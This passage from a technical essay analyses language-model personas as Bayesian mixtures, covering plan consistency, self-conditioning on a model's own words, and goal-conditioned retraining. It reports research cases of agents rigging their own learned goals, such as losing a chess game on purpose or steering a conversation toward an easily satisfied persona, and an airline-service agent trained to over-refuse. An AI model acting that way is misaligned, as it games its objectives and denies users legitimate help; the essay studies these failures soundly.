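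*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes this as a kind of bet-settling. Alice and Bob each accept less influence if they turn out to be wrong in exchange for more if they turn out to be right. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise, Alice might change her beliefs on learning that Bob expects green, and the bet would lose its appeal.

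Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind that moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail a fifth of the time. In a run on a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. Eight successes are about six times as probable under the first owner's beliefs, since 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. In a run on a slippery lake, the first move failed, the first owner's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

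Desai and colleagues computed the agent's whole policy before its first move, including the turn that a spectator would see as abandoning one goal for another. In their simulation, the losing owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. An owner in that position has good reason to want out of the deal, and Critch and Russell add that such a contract works only if both sides still honour it after the bet is settled. A persona that loses posterior probability cannot back out in this way, although text in the context that favours it might bring it back.

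The theorem supports shifting weights in general, but personas are not quite like Alice and Bob. Alice gains weight when her predictions come true, whereas C gains probability when the text is what the model would expect with C in the conversation, even if C is bad at forecasting. The two kinds of evidence coincide only if each persona would predict the conversation just as the model does when it assumes that persona is present. C and B also haven't bargained over anything. In the paper's published NIPS 2018 reviews, one referee doubted that even human owners would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fairer deal to a more efficient one, and thought that owners might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. The narrower lesson for language models is that shifting weights do not by themselves show incoherence, and a model can be incoherent even if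 its weights stay fixed.

### What does break a plan

The consistency proof assumes that the likelihoods used to rank the plans are also used to interpret the text. If they differ, the proof no longer applies. Suppose s appears regardless of the persona, perhaps because a website pastes the same paragraph into every conversation. Then s carries no information, and C should stay at 0.8. A model that follows s anyway recommends Y, which is worth 2 on average, instead of X, which is worth 8.

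Whether that model is also inconsistent depends on what it believed at the start. If it always took the paragraph for a real signal, it planned to switch and did, so it followed a bad plan. If it would have called the paragraph irrelevant beforehand but changed its recommendation after reading it, it broke its plan. The paragraphs about music that changed ChatGPT's questionnaire scores look more like the second case, although the experimenters did not ask the model in advance whether it expected them to matter. Smaller misjudgements can also make switching a mistake. If the probability of s is 0.8 under B, switching is no longer worthwhile once the true probability of s under C exceeds 0.2. A model can also misjudge its own replies, because they enter the context as if they were fresh evidence about its persona.

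Changing scales can break a plan with no evidence at all. Siniscalchi (2011) attaches a condition to the standard result: Bayesian updating yields dynamic consistency if the person's attitudes to risk stay the same. For a mixture of personas, the common scale has to stay the same too. Imagine a system that, at each choice, rescales every persona's values so that the best option on offer scores 10 and the worst scores 0. A user is considering the deposit account, the shares or lottery tickets:

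| Option | C's score | B's score | Average with C at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit account | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Shares | 8 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Lottery tickets | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The system plans to recommend the shares, but the lottery closes before it does. Rescaling the scores for the two remaining options lowers C's score for the shares from 8 to 0, because they are now the worst option. The deposit account still averages 8, but the shares average 2, so the system recommends the deposit account. The posterior stays at 0.8 throughout. The system drops its plan because it loses an option that it was never going to choose. Rescaling is appealing because it seems to treat every persona equally.

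The top-persona rule breaks plans even with perfect evidence and fixed scales. In the signal example, the system starts out acting as C, so it ranks plans by C's values alone and chooses "always X", worth 10. When s arrives, B has probability 0.8, and the system recommends Y, which is worth nothing to C. A system that followed the averaging rule would also recommend Y after s, so the final answer alone cannot distinguish the two. They differ in whether they would rather wait for the signal or commit to X at the start. The averaging system prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 9.2 and committing is worth 8. The top-persona system expects s one time in five, so by C's values waiting is worth only 8 and committing is worth 10. It would give up nearly 2 units to commit to X at the start, which suggests how a trader might profit from it.

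When the two personas are almost equally probable, the rule also lets a trivial change in the evidence change the model's aims completely. If C has probability 0.51, a sentence that is 1.1 times as probable under B lowers it to about 0.49, and the rule switches from C's aims to B's. If a compromise worth 7 to both personas is available, the averaging rule would choose it both before and after the sentence.

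The sampling rule fits the proof less neatly. After s, it recommends Y with probability 0.8 and X with probability 0.2. Without s, it recommends X with probability 0.95. Because it draws at random, it departs from the best plan 8% of the time overall, and its average value is 8.6 instead of 9.2. Updating improves the rule's average value, since drawing a recommendation at the start, with X at probability 0.8, would be worth only 6.8.

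Caution can also cause reversals. A designer who is unsure how probable each persona is might work with a range of probabilities and choose whatever does best in the worst case. Hanany and Klibanoff show the problem with an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The chooser considers any probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. Yellow wins a prize in any case, and the chooser must pick either red or black as a second winning color. The chooser plans to pick red, because the worst-case chance of winning is then 2/3, against 7/12 with black. Then the chooser learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the range. The worst-case chance is now 3/7 for red and 4/9 for black, so the chooser switches to black, even though each update was correct. Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency by letting the update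 depend on the plan and on the available options.

### If there is no right persona

There may be no right persona for the model to discover, though the proof assumes there is one. In the game of twenty questions, the chatbot never had an object in mind, and by the same reasoning it may never have been C or B. Text that makes B more probable would then be no evidence about whose values ought to count. Critch raises the same worry about the hidden coin in his own proof, calling the coin "merely a fiction". The coin links how the world works to whose aims deserve to be served, which many philosophers would regard as confusing facts with values.

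The worry is easy to answer for some signals. Suppose s is a user's remark that they can afford to lose the money and want an aggressive adviser. There is a fact about what the user wants, and the posterior over personas can be treated as beliefs about that fact. The worry is serious when the text changes the model's aims without giving evidence about any such fact, as a long conversation in a certain tone might do.

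Now consider the case where the weights and the signal are the same, but we no longer assume that s reveals which persona is right. The signal still arrives one time in five and still moves the weight on C to 0.2. The model could value outcomes by its starting weights, which make X worth 8 and Y worth 2. "Y after s, otherwise X" is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, less than the 8 for "always X", so the model would plan X and break the plan when s arrived. Alternatively, it could value each outcome by the weights it will hold when the outcome occurs. The switching plan is then worth 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.2, as before, and the model will keep to it.

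So the same shift can be consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether the early model defers to its later weights. If there is a fact about which persona is right, the early model has a reason to defer, just as the investor has a reason to trust her later, better-informed self. If there is no such fact, the algebra still works but doesn't give the model a reason to defer. Ulysses could plan by the values he will have on the island, but he has himself tied to the mast because he does not accept those values as his standard.

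Suppose the model does defer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied what can go wrong for an agent that learns its goals while pursuing them, and their results show how much of the ideal case survives. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and lets a parent's answer settle which career to value. Banking pays a reward of 10 to a child who values banking, and medicine pays 1 to a child who values medicine. Three versions differ in what the child believes about the parents:

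- The parents agree, but the child does not know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.
- Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Since the parents may disagree, there is no single fact to find, but the child cannot make either answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. This is unriggable learning.
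- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child picks its values by picking a parent, so the learning is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning always has the same best behaviour as some process that learns about hidden facts. There therefore need not be a fact about which persona is right, as long as nothing the model does can change the weights it expects to end up with. This condition is stronger than calibration. *Reward function learning the learning process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that an agent's weights can correctly forecast its later weights, given how it will act, and still depend on how it acts.

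The theorem's hidden facts can be strange. If both parents would say "banker", the matching fact is that the child should value one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent proposed. Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black. The agent normally wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to want the opposite side to win. The learning is unriggable because the odds of wanting white to win remain even. Losing is easier than winning, so the agent makes the arrangement and then loses on purpose.

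An agent whose learning is riggable can still be dynamically consistent if it scores each complete history by the weights held at the end, because that standard stays fixed. But the standard can lead to absurd plans. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child asks her anyway, becomes a banker and scores 9, whereas asking the father would have scored 1. Asking the mother was the worse choice under either career's reward alone. In a simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", an agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It could predict their answer, but its goal would change only if it heard them say it. A language model that deferred to its later weights could similarly steer a conversation towards whichever persona was easiest to satisfy, while keeping to its plan at every step.

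## What if the model treats its own words as evidence of who it is?

A model writes much of the conversation it reads. A user's message can contain new information, but the model's own reply is a stranger kind of evidence because the model produced it from what was already in the context.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain what goes wrong when a system that has learned to predict other people's actions starts acting for itself. The system treats its own actions as evidence of hidden facts, just as it treated theirs. In the paper, those facts are about the world, such as where a prize is. When a model treats its own words as evidence of its persona, the same habit can help as well as harm.

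### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model predicts these recordings as well as possible. It assigns probability 1/2 to the expert opening either box. Once a recording shows the expert opening box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right.

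Then the model has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it opens box 1. Write θ for the box with the prize and *a* for the chosen box. Bayes' rule, applied as before, gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model now predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1. It would have predicted box 2 with equal certainty if the coin had landed the other way, and half the time the box it chooses contains a frog instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because it came from knowing where the prize was, but the model's choice came only from a coin toss.

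The remedy comes from the study of causation. Conditioning on an action means treating it as something observed and reasoning back to its likely causes. Treating the action as an intervention, written do(*a*), means assuming that the actor set it without access to those causes, so that it carries no information about them. If *o* is what the model finds in the box, the updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

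$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Treating the action as an intervention drops the factor P(*a* | θ), the evidence from the action itself, so the model updates only on the action's results. The model therefore keeps the probability of each box at 1/2 until it looks inside.

Ortega and colleagues also compared the updates on five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. In three runs with conditioning, it settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. In three runs with intervening, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

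Three runs prove little, but the arithmetic shows why conditioning gets stuck. Playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any one other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Winning nothing multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Playing the machine and losing therefore still doubles the odds that it is the best.

Language models can make the same mistake. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then reads its own sentence naming Maxwell as the author. People who wrote such sentences in the training text usually knew the answer, so the model becomes surer of its guess and builds on it. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictor on its own actions eliminates this delusion in idealised decision problems.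 Developers often use this kind of training on assistants, and reducing the delusion may be one reason why the training helps.

### When the hidden fact is the speaker

Ortega and colleagues point out that whether a model should treat its own actions as evidence depends on the order of cause and effect. If a prize is already in a box when the model chooses one, the choice is no evidence of where the prize is. If the prize went into whichever box the model opened, the model would be right to be certain of finding it. Likewise, a chatbot's persona may not be settled before it speaks, much like the secret object when a model hosts a game of twenty questions. In that case, writing as a cautious adviser may be what makes the chatbot one, and it can correctly infer its persona from its words. But if the persona stands in for a fact about what the user wants, the model's own advice is no evidence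 about that fact, and treating it as evidence would be a delusion.

Under the sampling rule, a model that conditions on its own words behaves exactly as if it had drawn one persona at the start and kept it. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the model produces outputs *a*₁ to *a*ₜ one at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole series is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

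$$P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1)\cdots P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

The same probability can be split by persona:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(a_1 \mid \theta)\,P(a_2 \mid \theta,a_1)\cdots P(a_t \mid \theta,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, drawing θ once from its starting probabilities and letting that persona write the whole episode. Each possible episode is equally likely under both procedures, so transcripts alone cannot show which one a system follows, and a system that stores no persona can still act as if it had picked one.

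Intervening has the opposite effect. It helps the slot-machine player, but it would make an adviser too inconsistent to be useful. If the model's words don't change the posterior, the model in effect draws a new persona for each output. In the savings example, C has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2. Suppose C always recommends the deposit account (X) and B always recommends the shares (Y). A model that conditions on its first recommendation will always repeat it, while a model that ignores it gives the same recommendation twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ten recommendations in a row will all match only 11% of the time.

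Real characters overlap more than this, so a single remark rarely identifies the speaker. Suppose the model writes a plan to recommend X, and such a plan is three times as likely from C as from B. The odds of C over B rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the probability of C rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The chance that the model later recommends X rises by the same amount. Writing the plan makes the model more likely to follow it, because the plan is evidence that the speaker is someone who would carry it out. In the remaining 8% of cases, B wrote the plan and later returns to its usual behavior instead of following it.

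A second sentence of the same strength would raise the probability of C to 0.97. But if, after only the first sentence, the user supplies the text that is 16 times as likely under B, the odds of C fall from 12 to 0.75. The probability of C is then 0.43, compared with 0.2 if the model had not written that sentence.

### Where the equivalence fails

As that last case shows, the proof of equivalence holds only if outside text that enters an episode does not itself favour a persona. Text that does favour one shifts the model's posterior over personas, whereas a persona drawn at the start and kept would not change.

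The equivalence also requires the model to update exactly. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) uses the equivalence to draw from a posterior by having a model fill in missing outcomes one at a time, conditioning each on the observed outcomes and those already filled in. According to *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the error in such a procedure depends on how much worse the model predicts than the true distribution would. Current language models may be far from updating exactly, since their forecasts drifted when Falck and colleagues let them fill in missing answers with their own guesses.

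The sampling must be unmodified as well. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. Suppose B opens a paragraph with a joke 95% of the time and C does so 45% of the time, and that each opening is a single token. If C has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2, the probability of a joke is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55.

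At temperature 1, the model jokes in three paragraphs in a row 24% of the time. At temperature 0, it does so every time, and the three jokes lower the probability of C from 0.80 to 0.30. A serious first paragraph would have raised it to 0.98, but the model never writes one at temperature 0. Jokes are only slightly more likely than not, but temperature 0 makes them certain, and the model then treats them as if they had been sampled at temperature 1. A minority persona can therefore take over even if the user does nothing to encourage it.

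In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models behave as if they had made a choice once and kept to it. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate runs, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, asking each question 200 times. If someone picks one number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" add up to 1. For seven of the models, they added up to 0. Three models came within 0.2 of 1, but one of them, a version of GPT-4o, had totals of 1.6 when the range was 1 to 5 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

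Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never settle on a number. Their test shows that most of these models do not answer with the probabilities that a mixture of honest players would produce. It does not quite establish their conclusion, because a model with no number in mind would also pass if it said "yes" to each number as often as people who had picked one. The proof requires the mixture's probabilities but not a hidden number.

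In another game run by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It finished 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%. The lack of a settled object therefore cannot explain most of the contradictions, and writing the object down did not reliably keep this model consistent. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better.

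### When the system averages instead

Under the averaging rule, the system never draws a persona, so its words cannot reveal which one it drew. Conditioning on them breaks plans.

Suppose persona C has probability 0.4 and persona B has 0.6. With the same values as before, X is worth 4 on average and Y is worth 6, so the system plans Y, which is to recommend the shares. It begins by listing the risks of owning shares. Both personas value such a list, so the averaging rule would choose it whatever their weights. But if each persona acted alone, C would write such a list three times as often as B.

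If the system now reads the list as the work of one adviser or the other, the odds of C rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and its probability from 0.40 to 0.67. X is then worth 6.7 and Y 3.3, so the system recommends the deposit account. It has only taken the first step of its own plan and has learned nothing about the user or the market. By its original weights, it has exchanged an option worth 6 for one worth 4.

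The general proof that Bayesian updating preserves plans does not cover this switch, because the system updated with the wrong likelihood ratio. It would have written the list under any weights, so the correct ratio was 1. If it had treated the list as an intervention, C would have stayed at 0.4 and the plan would have held.

A sophisticated chooser that could not avoid conditioning on its own words would foresee the switch and, by its present weights, would give up up to 2 units to prevent it. It might leave out the warning about risks, even though both personas want the user to have it.

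If the system's words really did settle which persona it is, its new weights over personas would be accurate. But it could then choose its aims by choosing its words, which is the riggable kind of learning that Armstrong and colleagues describe, and the original plan would be just as broken.

### Answers and errors that feed back

Experiments can test whether current models treat their own words differently from other people's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then either showed the model its answer or blanked it out, in most cases added advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer.

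Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the original answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. This gap disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the displayed answer to another model. When Gemma was shown its own answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer.

A city's latitude is a fixed fact, so Gemma's earlier guess should have carried no weight, as with the boxes. The result makes more sense if Gemma was inferring what the speaker would say next, since someone who has just answered "b" will probably answer "b" again. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were noise from sampling twice. Gemma also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows, so it was not firmly attached to its own answer.

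A model's mistakes also affect its later output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning and very little knowledge. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an early slip did not make every later answer count as wrong.

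Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record had no errors, which is an effect of length. But the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but their accuracy also fell when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and compare it to drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

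The persona account predicts part of this. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to being a careful bookkeeper who gets 2% of sums wrong, and 0.1 to being a careless one who gets half wrong. On the first turn, it makes an error with probability 0.068. After an error, the probability of another is 0.37, and after a correct answer it is 0.046. Averaged over all episodes, the error rate on the second turn is still 0.068. Exact updating sorts episodes into careful and careless ones without making the average worse. In the experiment, average accuracy fell over the turns. Length explains some of that fall, and the rest may be because the models don't update exactly.

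Sinha and colleagues found one exception, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. These models kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The software had deleted their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Step-by-step reasoning did not help models without this training, and instructions to check earlier answers gave mixed results.

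Later work suggests that reasoning offers less protection when the model has to read the mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions.

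The drafts in the main test came from the three strongest open models on each task, so a mistake can hurt a model's performance even if that model didn't write it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also suggests this. It presented randomly chosen wrong answers as errors by the user or by the assistant. Models tended to repeat them, grew more susceptible as the errors accumulated, and became more confident after seeing answers in the context, even incorrect ones.

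*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) claims a stronger link to the model's own work. Small coding models solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems when they could see their own failed program than when they tried again from scratch. Seeing two solved examples from other tasks did no harm, which the paper takes as proof that the harm is specific to self-conditioning. But those examples also came from the model's own past work, so the harm could equally come from seeing a failure or any attempt at the same problem. The disadvantage disappeared for a model with 7 billion parameters.

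Most of these results could be explained equally well by the model copying text from its context or by it inferring who is speaking. Kumaran's experiment is the best evidence for more than copying, because changing only the name attached to an answer changed the answer's effect. Either mechanism would help a model keep to what it had written, whether that was a plan or a mistake.

One way to stop errors from spreading is to remove the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this on real conversations. Replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often left the quality of responses unchanged while using about an eighth of the context. More than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history. Long plans are harder, because if the deleted replies were the only evidence of which adviser was speaking,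 the model draws its persona again, and its next recommendation will match its last only 68% of the time.

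## Does the model expect its plan to be carried out by someone else?

To choose a good first step, a model has to predict the later ones. A model that acts by prediction learned to predict from other people's behaviour, so it may misjudge its own. Douglas and colleagues call this fault predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model chooses its current action as if a typical agent from the training data, rather than the model itself, would choose the later ones.

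### The three-card game

A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds earns a reward of 1. If the first pick is a heart, the player gets a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever they pick next. Every other sequence earns nothing, so the best strategy is to pick three diamonds.

Suppose developers train a model on games in which people picked every card at random, and it learns to predict those games perfectly. Each game's record begins with a token that shows whether the player won. To make the model play well, the developers set this token to "won" and let the model continue the record, a technique called goal conditioning. The model then picks each card as often as the winners in its training data did.

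Random players who open with a heart win half of their games. Those who open with a diamond need two more diamonds, which they pick a quarter of the time. If *R* stands for a win, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid R) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

The model therefore opens with a diamond only one time in three. It wins every time it does, because every winner in the data who opened with a diamond went on to play two more, and the model does the same. Its chance of winning after a diamond is 1, but it chose its opening as if the chance were 1/4. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions about random players are already correct.

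The opening card is also evidence about who is playing, which connects the game to personas. Suppose a tenth of the players in the data are experts who always play three diamonds. The model then opens with a diamond 49% of the time, or 82% if the context makes an expert and a random player equally likely. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well.

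A sophisticated chooser also avoids plans its later self would spoil, but it forecasts that self correctly. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he really would stay on the island. In the card game, a sophisticated chooser would foresee two more diamonds and open with a diamond. A naive chooser would do the same, and here it would be right to trust its plan. The incoherent model guards against mistakes it would never make. It does not abandon the diamond plan once it has begun, so it loses by not starting good plans.

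The caution would be justified if the goal did not last. If the "won" token dropped out of the context after the first card, the model would play the other two at random, and a heart would be the better opening. A model whose persona is likely to shift has a similar reason to avoid plans that depend on keeping its current persona. The opening move alone is not enough to tell whether a model is incoherent or sophisticated, because that depends on what the model would do next.

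### Retraining on the model's own wins

One remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and train it on those. Douglas and colleagues describe this with a goal-conditioning operator, *G*. It takes a policy π, which gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, and returns the policy of π's winners:

$$G(\pi)(a \mid s) = p_\pi(a \mid s, R=1)$$

Applying *G* once to the random players gives the model that opens with a diamond one time in three. That model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so half of its winning games open with a diamond. The next version therefore opens with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond.

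| Rounds of conditioning | Opens with a diamond | Wins | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.03 |

The last column applies the paper's measure of incoherence to every position from which the player can still win. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

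$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical, and it grows as *P* gives more probability to actions that *Q* considers unlikely. Incoherence is the sum, over all states, of the divergence between the winners' policy and the policy itself:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\big(G(\pi)(a \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

Most of the fall in the table comes from the second and third cards, which the first round of conditioning fully corrects. The opening is still wrong two times in three, but it contributes only 0.06. A policy that opened with a diamond one time in a hundred and then played perfectly would score 0.004, because one round of conditioning would barely change it. So a low score does not show that a policy is good, and incoherence can rise for a while as a policy improves.

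Douglas and colleagues prove that if the starting policy gives every action in every state some probability, repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy and incoherence falls to zero. With only one decision to make, the proof is short. After *k* rounds, the odds between two actions are

$$\frac{\pi_k(a_1)}{\pi_k(a_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(a_1)}{\pi_0(a_2)} \times \left(\frac{P(R \mid a_1)}{P(R \mid a_2)}\right)^k$$

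If *a*₁ is less likely to win than *a*₂, the last factor shrinks towards zero and *a*₁ disappears. In longer games, the argument works backwards from the last decision, which settles first and fixes the true value of the decision before it, and so on to the opening.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, prove that no round of conditioning lowers the average return. They also show that when the effects of actions are certain, several rounds of retraining are equivalent to one round with a stricter standard of success. In the card game, four rounds give the same policy as inferring which three cards a random player probably held, given that those cards won four times in a row. Three diamonds would always win all four times, while a sequence beginning with a heart would do so one time in sixteen. Developers can therefore spend the extra compute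 on retraining the model or on selecting among many attempts each time they use it.

The same paper redefines incoherence to separate it from poor play. The new measure compares a policy with one that weights each action by its chance of success if the original policy makes all the later choices. In one version, the weights are proportional to those chances, so a coherent card player who is twice as likely to win after opening with a diamond as with a heart opens with the diamond two thirds of the time. This player predicts its own later play correctly but still does worse than the best strategy.

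### Padlocks and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues ran two experiments on small networks. The first used a padlock with 15 switches to test for the same self-delusion as in the prize and frog problem. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The recorded experts always knew the code, so the model learned that the lock would open once a player had set the last switches.

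The researchers measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's forecast of success and the true chance. It began at 1.39, the score of a forecaster who is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced it to 0.18. The retraining mainly taught the model how often it failed; it opened the lock about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%.

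The second experiment tested incoherence in noughts and crosses. The researchers trained a network with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. They scored a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and averaged the results over four repetitions.

| Conditioned model | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
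|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, but incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model went first, incoherence ended higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining helps, but weak evidence that it helps by removing incoherence. Karwowski and Douglas found a closer link with their revised measure. They applied the operator four times on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, and the fall in incoherence closely tracked the rise in returns (an average correlation of 0.98 within each problem). These were exact calculations on problems with at most 122 states and did not involve a language model.

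### From card games to chat models

The theorem covers finite games that end in a clear win or loss, and a model conditioned explicitly on winning. Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Karwowski and Douglas call the exact connection between goal conditioning and this kind of training an open problem.

*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model attempts a task several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. In an idealised version where each attempt either succeeds or fails, each update moves the model towards the actions in its own successful attempts. This is the same target as *G*, but each update moves the model only part of the way. Real training also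 stops after a finite number of steps, and developers often penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Training that rewards single replies gives the model no practice in predicting how its own later replies will turn out.

Yu and colleagues also trained agents to forecast their next few actions, using only successful attempts. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B then succeeded in 72.5% of tasks in a simulated science laboratory, up from 64.5% with GRPO alone. In another test, they used a separate forecaster to help an agent choose among eight candidate actions. The forecaster raised a GRPO agent's success rate from 62.5% to 70% after 150 training steps, but only from 69% to 72% after 250. It did not help the agent that already made forecasts. Ordinary training seems to leave out some useful information about upcoming actions, though less of it as training continues.

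These forecasts describe what the agent does when it succeeds, which can differ from what it will do. In an airline customer-service test, refusing a request was often the easiest way to succeed, so refusals dominated the successful attempts. The agent learned to refuse too often, and its success rate fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

### Whom does a model describe when it predicts itself?

The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that training and strategic dealings with people should lead models to anticipate their own actions. The argument is conceptual, and the largest direct test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), gives it little support. The researchers measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, then asked each model to predict its own results. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user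 objected. They scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
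| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own peculiarities. This is similar to the card player's mistake, but here the typical agent is another AI assistant. Frontier models did not reliably do better. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

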